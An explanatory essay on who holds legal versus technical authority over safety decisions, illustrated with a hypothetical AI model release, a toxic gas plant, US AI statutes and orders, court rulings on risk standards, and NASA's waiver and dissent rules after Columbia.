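# Separating legal and technical authority over safety decisions in high-hazard regulation and AI development

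## Safety decisions and the two kinds of authority behind them

Before a reactor starts up, a rocket lifts off, a medicine goes on sale or an AI company releases a model, someone has to decide that it may go ahead. That decision usually rests on two judgements. Engineers and scientists mostly judge the evidence on how likely harm is, how bad it would be and whether the safeguards are good enough. Lawyers mostly judge what the law, or a binding rule inside the organisation, requires before anyone may proceed. Institutions differ a good deal in how much power they give each group and in who may overrule it.

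In a hypothetical case, an AI company has a model on the market and has trained it further to write and repair software. The company's safety framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides, and it requires safety engineers to review any new or "substantially modified" model before release. The engineers test the update and report that the model now exploits software flaws it used to miss, and that the filter meant to block requests for such exploits lets one in twenty through. They ask for six more weeks. The general counsel concludes that the review rule does not apply because, in her view, the update is not a substantial modification. The extra training was small compared with the original run. The launch is nine days away, and the chief executive has both memos.

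The disputed phrase comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires developers to publish a report when they release a "substantially modified" model. The statute's definitions, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), do not include the phrase. Instead, large developers must describe how they decide when a model has changed enough to qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found a similar gap around "material modification", the phrase that determines when a developer must republish its framework. The first person to interpret these phrases will normally work for the developer.

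The engineers' report is a safety assessment, which is a documented technical judgement about how likely and how severe a harm is, and whether the safeguards suffice. The lawyer's memo does not affect that judgement, because if the filter fails on one request in twenty, it does so whether or not the review was compulsory.

Legal authority is the power, given by a law or binding rule, to say what a rule means or to make a decision that binds others. In this company, the chief executive can decide for the company and bind its staff. The general counsel also has legal authority if the company's rules make her reading of the framework final. Otherwise, her reading is advice, which the chief executive may decline.

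Technical authority is the power, given to people for their expertise, to settle a technical safety question or approve departures from a technical requirement. Expertise alone does not confer this power. The engineers have it if the framework requires their approval before release, but they are only advisers if all it requires from them is a report. Their finding is binding only because of the review rule, so a ruling that the rule does not apply makes the finding non-binding, even if nobody disputes the test results.

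An override is a decision that takes effect despite an unchanged safety assessment or recommendation. If the chief executive releases the model on schedule while the engineers' report stands, he has overridden them, even if the lawyer read the rule correctly. It is not an override if the engineers run more tests and withdraw their objection. If the lawyer's memo arrives before anyone has tested the model, there is no assessment to override, and the model reaches the public without a safety judgement. A disputed legal clearance at OpenAI in 2023 raised a question of this kind.

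The two memos also differ in what follows from them. If the lawyer is right, the company may release without a review, but that doesn't mean it must release or that release is safe. The chief executive can accept her memo in full and still give the engineers their six weeks. If she had concluded that the rule did apply, he would have had much less discretion, because skipping the review would have breached both the company's own rule and SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published.

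A dispute over a safety decision can be divided into three questions: who answers the legal question, who answers the technical one, and who may act against either answer. The same questions apply to a reactor, a drug or a ship.

### The people involved

The operator is the company or public body that runs the hazardous activity, such as a utility with a reactor or an airline with a fleet. In AI, the operator is usually called the developer. The operator holds most of the evidence and pays for any delay.

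An organisation's engineers, or a drug company's physicians and toxicologists, write its safety assessment. They know the system better than any outsider, but they are paid by the organisation whose plans they may have to delay.

The general counsel advises the company on what the rules require and prepares its defence if someone sues. Her client is the company, not the public. If she writes a memo saying that a review is unnecessary, the memo can be legally correct and still leave the hazard unexamined.

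On the government's side, the regulator's technical staff read the operator's assessment, inspect, and sometimes repeat the calculations. They then recommend an outcome, but usually cannot make a binding decision on their own. The regulator's legal office interprets the statute and carries out legal review, a check that a proposed decision is consistent with the law, not that it is safe.

The head of the agency, either a single administrator or a voting commission, normally signs the decision and so holds the legal authority. The agency head may also have to decide technical questions. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the US president assigned the director of the National Security Agency to set the level of cyber capability at which an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult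 other officials but does not need their agreement.

A minister, or in the United States a cabinet secretary, is the politician responsible for the field. Ministers set policy and often choose the agency's head, and some statutes let them overrule the agency. They answer to a legislature and to voters.

Courts generally become involved when somebody challenges a decision that another body has already made. Judges decide what the statute means, but they tend to defer to that body on its technical findings unless those findings fail a stated test.

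### Permission first, or answering afterwards

How much any of these people can do depends on whether the law requires permission before an activity begins. In a licensing regime, the law forbids the activity until a regulator permits it. The operator applies and submits evidence, the regulator's staff examine it, and the agency grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. Most countries regulate nuclear reactors and new prescription medicines this way. In the other kind of regime, the developer decides whether to go ahead and answers for the decision afterwards, through duties to disclose and report, penalties for breaching those duties, and lawsuits if someone is harmed.

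The invented case would run differently under each. Under a licence requirement, the product stays off the market while engineering work is unfinished, because the regulator has not yet given permission. The company has to persuade the regulator, whose own lawyers will also read the rule that the general counsel read. Where the developer decides, unfinished work stops the launch only if someone inside the company chooses to stop it. The general counsel's reading then applies on launch day, and an outsider may test it only months later, if ever. The contrast is less clear in practice, because many licensing regimes let a licence holder judge whether a small change to an approved plant or product needs fresh approval. That brings the "substantial modification" argument back inside the licensed company.

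Some designs fall in between, such as a draft federal bill circulated by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which would leave developers free to release. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The government would therefore have to justify the halt, possibly with very little time, instead of the developer having to justify going ahead as it would under a licence.

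### Where AI development falls

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. SB 53 defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, general in its output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The federal order uses measured cyber capability instead, so the two definitions may cover different models.

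The California statute defines deployment as making a frontier model available to someone outside the company to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This excludes giving outsiders the model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, as well as use by the company's own staff. Internal use can also carry risks, and large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, by default every three months.

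The same large developers must also publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". They must review their risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy. They must publish a summary of the assessments before or at release, so the state may first see it on the day the public gets the model. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these duties requires developers to ask for permission. The statute also prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. The general counsel's memo might therefore protect the company against that charge, at least, even if a court later rejected the counsel's reading of the rule.

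Most frontier AI development in the United States, home to the leading developers, falls under the regime in which developers make safety decisions and answer for them afterwards. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the New York and Illinois statutes with SB 53 because they also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's statute takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the field. Bills in Congress would require evaluation before deployment, but Tam notes that none has become law. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy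 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Federal policy is voluntary on its face. The order that President Trump signed in June invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners, and it expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that licenses medicines, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Federal enforcement comes later in the process. In December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI, STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reported. Even the list of applicable laws is unsettled. A month before that announcement, a senior Pentagon official was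 still promising to publish one, according to Bensinger (2026), in *Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

Several critics think the arrangement is not really voluntary. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner cites two events from June 2026. The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for what Axios called a green light before launching it broadly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from a different political position.

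They are partly right about the strongest models, because a company that has watched a competitor lose a product will not treat the next request as optional. But the government imposed its control on Anthropic's models after their release, and no statute makes release unlawful until an official approves it. A developer also cannot find out what it would have to show, since the framework was still unpublished in October, as Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions*. The power the government has exercised looks more like an occasional veto over a handful of models than a licensing regime, and all other developers still decide for themselves.

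China may be the main exception. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, says China's registration process has become a licensing regime with a state veto over AI products. However, the institute opposes government vetting of models, and the claim needs better evidence than this one source provides.

Whether AI should move towards licensing is disputed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the California approach, arguing that companies hold much of the expertise and that rules written too early may lock in the wrong practices. It favours letting companies manage the risk, while requiring them to disclose the evidence and giving public bodies the means to check it. The James Madison Institute also objects that an official whose approval a company needs to earn revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety. That objection is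 strongest against secret, discretionary approval and weaker against a licence with published criteria and a right to go to court. Conner, who fears the same abuse, asks Congress to attach disclosure and judicial review to any power to restrict a model.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that developers who submit models for government testing can withdraw at any time, which the public would not accept in other dangerous industries. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment work. The delay suggests that a developer can restrain itself, but the same executives could also have decided to proceed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is now asking for mandatory testing by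 public agencies or licensed third parties, with the power to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities outpace its safeguards.

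## Telling a legal question from a technical one

Most questions in a safety dispute can be classified by what could change their answers. A question is technical if new evidence could change the answer while the wording of the rule stays fixed, and legal if a different reading of the rule could change the answer while the evidence stays fixed. If both could change the answer, the question is mixed.

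The AI company with the disputed software update faces all three kinds of question. The technical question is whether the filter lets one request in twenty through, since only more tests could change that figure. The legal question is whether "substantially modified" refers to the amount of extra training or to the change in what the model can do. Whether this update is a substantial modification is a mixed question.

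The general counsel answered that mixed question as if it were purely legal. Her memo relies on a legal interpretation, that the amount of training is what matters, and a factual claim, that the extra training was small. The engineers can check the factual claim. They can also tell her that a little training sometimes changes a model's abilities a great deal, which she should know before she settles on her interpretation. Splitting a mixed question usually shows who should answer each part.

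Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same evidence and the same reading of the rules. Suppose one harmful request in twenty gets through and the rules allow it. Engineers can estimate the harm and lawyers can confirm that release is lawful, but neither profession has special knowledge of how much risk other people should bear for the sake of a useful product. Whether the risk is tolerable is a value judgement, and it should be made by someone accountable to the people exposed, such as a legislature or an official to whom the legislature has given the choice. Where the developer decides for itself, the chief executive makes that judgement by default.

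### A worked example

In a second hypothetical case, a plant stores toxic gas near a town. The law limits the frequency of a "major release" to 1 in 100,000 per year. The plant's engineers estimate 3 in 100,000, of which earthquakes account for 2.2 and equipment faults for 0.8. The owner could lower the risk by strengthening the tanks. There are also three ways the plant could be called "compliant" without any physical change to it.

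The engineers could revise the estimate. Suppose they had used soil data from another site, and measurements at the plant cut the earthquake share from 2.2 to 0.1, lowering the total to 0.9. If the measurements are sound, the plant was always safer than its engineers thought, and the town has lost nothing. Technical staff should have authority over this step because only evidence can justify it. The step goes wrong when a manager keeps sending the calculation back until the answer is below 1. One useful check is whether the engineers would have accepted the new data if it had raised the figure.

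The lawyers could interpret the rule to exclude some failures. If "major release" covers only releases that begin with the plant's own equipment, the relevant figure is 0.8. This interpretation could be right, for instance if a separate law covers earthquakes, but the town still faces a risk of 3 in 100,000. The regulator's legal office should decide how to interpret the rule, subject to the courts. Before it decides, the engineers should tell it what the interpretation leaves out, and the written decision should give both figures.

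Finally, someone could raise the limit to, say, 5 in 100,000. The estimate and the meaning of the rule would stay the same, but the town would have to live with a risk that the law used to forbid. Only the legislature, or an agency head it has given that power, should change the limit, and they should do so openly and for every plant of that kind. An engineer or lawyer has no authority to change it in a memo.

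| Route to "compliant" | Figure compared with the limit (per 100,000 years) | Limit (per 100,000 years) | Best estimate of the town's risk (per 100,000 years) | Who should own it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the estimate | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9, if the new data are sound | Technical staff |
| Read the rule narrowly | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | Legal office, subject to the courts |
| Raise the limit | 3 | 5 | 3 | Legislature or its delegate |

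In a real case, the engineers' 3 might be a best estimate within a range from 1 to 9, and the statute might not specify whether the limit applies to the best estimate or to the top of the range. The range is a technical matter, but which point to compare with the limit is a question about the statute's meaning. If the statute doesn't settle it, whoever picks the point also decides how much caution the law requires.

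### Legal words with technical content

Many safety laws use a phrase such as "reasonably practicable" instead of a number, and somebody has to work out what it requires at a particular mine or reactor.

The English Court of Appeal interpreted "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a widow's claim against the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (an underground passage). According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal charity's summary of the case, an owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. The court held that the phrase was narrower than "physically possible". In the passage of *Edwards v National Coal Board* that later cases quote, Lord Justice Asquith told owners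 to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

Suppose that propping a tunnel costs £1,000 and prevents harm worth £800. The owner would be excused under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but not under Asquith's test, because £1,000 is not grossly more than £800. The judges had therefore settled who must prove the point and which way to lean when cost and benefit are close. How likely the roof was to fall and what the props would cost remained questions for mining engineers. Asquith gave no ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross, so whoever applied the test next had to decide part of the question of acceptable risk. In practice that was first the mine owner. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974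 uses the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", for most of its duties, and the older cases still influence how people understand it.

American judges had a harder time with "significant risk". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace exposure limits on behalf of the Secretary of Labor, cut the limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence that it did so at 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to presume that no level was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly achieve.

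The US Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene decision, struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote the lead opinion, no part of which had more than four of the nine votes. He read the statute as allowing OSHA to tighten a limit only after finding that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk. OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, and it had not tried to.

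Stevens left the science and much of the value judgement to OSHA. He wrote that the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. OSHA would also decide, in the first instance, what counted as significant. He gave only two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. Chief Justice Burger, concurring, called the choice between those extremes a policy judgement for the Secretary.

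An industry witness had estimated that, on his most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, which is half of Stevens's one-in-a-thousand marker and far above one in a billion. OSHA might have argued that even its opponents' upper estimate was a significant risk. Instead it rejected the estimate as unreliable and relied on its policy, so nobody directly answered the question of how much risk was too much.

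Justice Marshall, dissenting for four justices, objected that the court had thrown out the rule without setting aside any of the Secretary's findings. His larger worry was that when the evidence is too poor to show that a risk is significant, putting the burden of proof on the agency leaves workers exposed in the meantime. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote against the limit, thought Congress had avoided the real question of whether cost should ever justify disregarding the statistical possibility of future deaths. He would have struck down that part of the statute so that Congress would have to decide.

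The new reading soon determined the outcome of another case. According to a US Department of Justice brief, medical experts agreed that the dust in cottonseed oil mills was biologically active and unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. The Secretary nevertheless found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits could substantially reduce. The experts and the Secretary could both be right, because dust can be biologically active, and workers can need monitoring, without the risk meeting that legal test.

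The Atomic Energy Act requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" before anyone operates a reactor. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule on backfits, which are changes it orders at plants it has already licensed. The rule generally required a backfit's safety benefit to justify its cost. It made an exception for changes needed to meet the existing standard of adequate protection, but the NRC told the court that it would still consider cost whenever it set a new standard.

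In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the rule. It read the Act as having two tiers. Under the first, the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and impose it, without considering cost. Under the second, it may order improvements beyond that level and weigh cost as strictly as it likes. The judges approved an earlier ruling by the NRC's predecessor that a power plant "is no safer because it is needed". One of the three, Judge Williams, refused to join the part about ignoring cost. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that the economic damage from closing reactors would kill more people than the safety measures would save, and thought such damage should bear on what is "adequate".

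The court barred the NRC from considering cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but it did not fix the level of safety. The judges said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk and that the commission must decide which measures it requires. A commissioner who finds a measure too expensive can still vote that the plant is adequately protected without it, and unless the commission has stated what "adequate" means, an outsider will struggle to tell whether cost played a part. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, saw the problem and asked for "objective criteria" to separate the two tiers. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld a revised rule that lacked such criteria.

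NRC commissioner William Ostendorff later described many, if not all, of the issues that reach the commission as a matter of how much risk its members will accept. According to the American Nuclear Society article that quoted him, neither the courts nor the NRC had thought numerical criteria practical. The gas plant had a published limit, so a neighbour could see if someone raised it. Under a standard like adequate protection, a decision can use the same wording whether the estimated risk is lower or the decision-makers are more willing to accept it. It therefore matters who writes the wording, and lawyers and engineers at the NRC came to dispute that question over a small reactor called the BWRX-300.

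### Questions that evidence cannot settle

The test depends on whether new evidence would change the answer, which is a weakness because sometimes nobody can get that evidence. If fifty plants like the one in the example ran for forty years each, they would complete 2,000 plant-years. The expected number of releases in that time is 0.06 at the estimated rate and 0.02 at the legal limit. Almost certainly there would be no release in either case, and the record would not show whose figure was right.

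Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and trans-science* (1972). They are questions of fact that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit then in force for the public, raises the mutation rate in mice. Extrapolating in a straight line from high doses suggests an increase of half a per cent. Confirming that at the 95 per cent confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at around 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking that estimate would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and the calculation might omit a type of failure nobody had thought of.

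Weinberg divided questions about reactor safety into scientific and trans-scientific ones. Experts agree on what happens if every safety rod fails at once, which is a scientific question, but qualified experts disagree on whether that could ever happen, which is a trans-scientific one. He wanted scientists to settle the scientific questions by their own methods and say plainly where their knowledge stopped. For trans-scientific questions, he favoured something like a court hearing, because cross-examination by the other side might force experts to admit the limits of their knowledge. He left purely ethical choices to politics. On his account, some questions that look technical should not go to technical staff alone.

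Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, found the distinction useful but thought Weinberg had combined two kinds of question. In a letter also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, he separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Waiting can help only with the second kind. The AI company's engineers asked for six weeks because they expected to learn something from more testing. Six weeks would not help answer the mouse question, and a regulator facing one like it has to decide without the answer.

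*Trans-science as a Vocation*, a later critique, goes further and argues that facts and values are necessarily entangled in expert advice, because liberal democracies rely on experts to make their decisions legitimate. If so, asking scientists to mark where science ends will not produce a clean border, since deciding where to put it is partly a political act. Weinberg partly conceded this when he wrote that experts often disagree about how far their expertise extends. His rods example still survives the objection fairly well, because some questions can fall clearly on one side of the border even though it may be blurred in places.

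The US National Research Council, an arm of the national academies of science and engineering, tried to bring a similar distinction into government practice. Its 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors establish whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with dose and how much of the substance people encounter, then combine the results into a description of the risk. Managers weigh that description against cost, feasibility and the law to decide what to do. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two activities distinct in their reasoning and to write down the assessment before choosing a policy. It advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation because they and the managers need to talk to each other.

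The committee knew that assessment involved value judgments. Assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence, for example by choosing how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and science often permits more than one choice. OSHA had filled such a gap by presuming that no level of benzene was safe. The committee recommended written guidelines so that an agency would choose its assumptions in advance. If it chose them case by case, someone might pick assumptions to get a particular result.

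The main criticism since then is that the 1983 scheme encourages agencies to treat assessment as a closed technical stage that ends before debate about values begins. The council's own *Understanding Risk* (1996) warned that assessors working this way may answer a question the people affected were not asking, and urged agencies to involve those people from the start. The council's later *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the distinction but recommended that managers set out their options first, so that assessors would study the differences between them that mattered. The legal scholars Wendy Wagner and Sheila Jasanoff have made the related criticism that agencies disguise policy choices as technical findings.

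These criticisms count against a strict sequence more than against the distinction itself. When neither the evidence nor the law settles which of two assumptions to use, choosing between them means deciding how much risk to accept. Assessors can leave that decision to the accountable official by reporting the result under each assumption. The gas plant's engineers would then report 1, 3 and 9 in 100,000, with the assumption behind each figure, and the official would have to say in writing which one the decision relied on.

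## Powers to advise, concur, block, waive and overrule

The official choosing among the gas plant's three estimates may have heard from engineers, lawyers and an outside panel. Each could truthfully claim to have a say in safety, but the plant's neighbours can learn almost nothing from that claim unless they know what happens when one of those people says no.

The safety framework determines whether the AI company's engineers can delay the release for the six more weeks of testing they want. If they are only advisers, the chief executive can release the model on schedule. If the framework requires their concurrence, a sign-off by an office that does not itself make the decision, the release waits until they sign or someone senior settles the disagreement. If they have a veto, their refusal blocks the release unless they change their minds or someone changes the framework.

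A waiver is written permission not to meet a requirement that applies to a particular case, and the requirement stays in force for other cases. The general counsel's memo was not a waiver, because she argued that the review requirement had never applied to the update. An override is a decision that goes against a finding. A single act can be both, as when a chief executive waives the review after the engineers have objected in writing.

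| Power | What happens when its holder says no | Way round the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing stops | None needed |
| Concur | The decision waits | Someone senior resolves the disagreement |
| Veto | The proposal fails | Change the holder's mind, or change the rule |
| Waive | The requirement still applies | Comply, or appeal if the rules allow it |
| Stop | The activity halts before anyone has proved it unsafe | The holder or a named superior allows a restart |
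| Override | The safety finding keeps whatever force it had | Appeal to someone higher, if there is anyone |

A signature block does not show which of these powers a signatory holds. NASA's requirements for managing space flight programmes define a concurrence as a documented agreement by a management official that a proposed course of action is acceptable (NASA, 2024). The definition alone does not settle whether a missing signature stops a launch, which depends on separate clauses on appeals and on who accepts the risk. The history of those clauses goes back to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

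### What the Columbia board found

Columbia broke up on re-entry in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA's safety staff had considerable formal power. Officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, and the headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness before each launch. But the safety organisations supporting the shuttle got most of their money from the shuttle programme. A programme bought safety work from the NASA centre where the safety staff were based, so the managers they oversaw paid for their jobs. The board found that this hampered the safety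 staff as independent advisers and limited their ability to oversee operations and report problems. They also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so in meetings they could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always had more information. One official at Johnson Space Center in Houston advised the programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work.

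Advice is worth much less when the person receiving it controls what the adviser can find out. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, while the engineers who assessed the foam strike needed its approval to collect evidence. The engineers asked for images of Columbia in orbit, and shuttle managers refused. They then had to prove that the strike had endangered the flight without the pictures that might have proved it.

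The programme also controlled waivers of its own technical requirements. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36 per cent of those waivers had gone ten years without review. A waiver is meant to cover one case, but if nobody reviews it, it has much the same effect as deleting the requirement.

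NASA had received most of this advice before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency, independent of the programmes. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety work still depended on programmes and centres for funding. Congress's auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, which would have let it stop any launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the three-key scheme imperfect, but agreed that an independent body should be able to shut down launch preparations.

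The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organisational recommendation was an independent Technical Engineering Authority, which would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard reporting systems and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The board also wanted NASA to report to Congress every year on its progress.

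The board drew heavily on three organisations with good records. Two were US Navy programmes, one for preventing submarine flooding and one for running ships' reactors. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force before launch. In the flooding programme, managers could relax a requirement only if both the technical office with final authority over it and a separate verification body agreed. The Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Rockets that the Aerospace Corporation had checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector.

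These figures are weaker evidence for independence than they look. The reactor programme also had unusually thorough training and directors who served for at least eight years, and the commercial rockets may have differed from the Air Force's in design and maturity. The board also picked organisations that had succeeded and did not look for any that had failed despite having independent technical authority. The evidence from NASA itself is stronger, because three outside reviews between 1986 and 1999 found that its safety staff were not independent enough, and the arrangement was still in place on Columbia's last flight.

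### Asking NASA for relief from a requirement

NASA now separates the managers who run missions from the offices that set its engineering, safety and medical standards. Programme authority belongs to the mission directorates and the programmes and projects below them. Technical authority starts with the Administrator, who heads the agency. In the December 2024 edition of the rules, it passes through the associate administrator to the chief engineer and the chief of safety, and from them to the directors of NASA's centres. The chief health and medical officer receives medical authority from the Administrator. Named individuals, such as a project's chief engineer, then hold technical authority for particular programmes. Most engineers on a project hold none, so they can raise a problem but cannot grant or refuse anything. The 2024 edition was due to expire in December 2025, so some details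 may have changed.

Suppose a programme building a crewed lander wants to save weight by fitting one shut-off valve on a fuel line where a NASA engineering standard requires two. Its manager cannot drop the second valve, because that decision belongs to the organisation that set the requirement, unless that organisation has delegated it. Programmes, in turn, own the non-technical requirements they derive from their mission goals, and an engineer with technical authority cannot grant relief from those.

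The manager therefore applies for relief from the requirement, giving reasons and an evaluation of the risk. NASA calls the relief a deviation if the manager requests it before the requirement is under formal change control, and a waiver if the request comes later. The deciding office must consult the other offices that helped set the requirement and obtain the concurrence of any with a substantial interest in it. According to NASA guidance, requests involving software often need approval from both engineering and safety.

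Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, written for an earlier edition of the rules, an engineer's refusal to grant a waiver binds the programme. The manager can accept the refusal, withdraw the request or appeal to higher levels of both programme and technical authority. The last appeal goes to the Administrator, so the engineer has a strong power of concurrence but no veto.

The manager might instead argue that the two-valve rule is irrelevant to this lander. NASA has a separate, lighter process for that claim. The project's own holder of engineering authority can rule an engineering requirement "non-applicable" without a waiver, although the request and approval stay on file. This is the closest NASA equivalent to the general counsel's memo, but an engineer outside the programme's chain of command makes the ruling. A manager who expects to lose a waiver request may be tempted to claim instead that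 the rule never applied, and the risk evaluation that a waiver would have required might then never be done.

### Accepting the risk and recording dissent

If NASA grants the waiver, the lander will fly with one valve. Under NASA's rules, the responsible programme, project or operations manager must accept any extra risk that remains, and is ultimately responsible for the safe conduct of the work. The manager can accept the risk only if the relevant engineering, safety or medical authorities concur on the technical merits, the safety organisation agrees that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear the risk consent to it.

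That consent may be the closest thing to a veto in the system, because the rules describe no specific way to proceed without it. But it is weaker than it sounds, because an official spokesperson and the astronauts' supervisors can together give it on the astronauts' behalf, and the supervisors may have their own reasons to want the flight.

An engineer who thinks the decision is wrong may agree to it anyway, disagree but support it, or raise a formal dissent. The dissent must reach at least two levels of management above the original decision. If there is time, the two sides write a joint paper setting out the facts they agree on and each side's position and recommendation. In an urgent case they can argue it orally and document it afterwards. The managers who decide must give the dissenter a written answer, and the dissenter can keep appealing as far as the Administrator. A centre director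 can ask for a faster route. Appeals of this kind give a junior engineer a way past an unsympathetic boss. The US nuclear regulator has its own concurrence and dissent procedures.

When a holder of technical authority and a programme manager disagree, they are supposed to resolve the disagreement before anyone acts, whenever possible. But the manager may "proceed at risk" during the appeal if they think that is best for the programme, provided that the next level up in both the technical and programme chains knows.

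The rules do not explain how the right to proceed during an appeal fits with the requirement for concurrence before anyone accepts a safety risk. The sensible reading is that the manager may keep building the one-valve fuel line, knowing that the programme may have to remove it, but may not launch the lander while the appeal is pending. Otherwise the right to proceed would amount to an override, because a later ruling could not undo the launch.

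### When the requirement comes from law

If the two-valve rule came from a federal regulation instead of a NASA standard, nobody at NASA could waive it. *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) bars the agency from authorising relief from federal, state or local regulations. NASA's headquarters safety office reviews the request and sends it to the responsible government body, which decides. NASA's managers cannot overrule a refusal.

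It may be hard to tell which requirements come from law, because NASA writes many of its own standards and some of them implement a statute, regulation, treaty or presidential order. A valve standard could look like an internal rule but also be how NASA meets a legal duty. A waiver would then release the programme from the standard but leave the duty in force, so NASA could break the law even if the lander complied with every NASA document.

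The person requesting relief must first confirm that the request does not conflict with federal statutes or regulations. The chief of safety or a delegate then decides whether to grant it. The chief keeps the decision for some subjects, including nuclear flight safety, planetary protection and the human-rating of spacecraft, and consults the Administrator and others as appropriate. Neither the 2021 directive nor NASA's 2024 provisions on technical authority, dissent and relief give the agency's lawyers a part in this process. An official can still ask for legal advice, and other NASA rules may require it, but under these provisions a request could be granted without a lawyer reading it.

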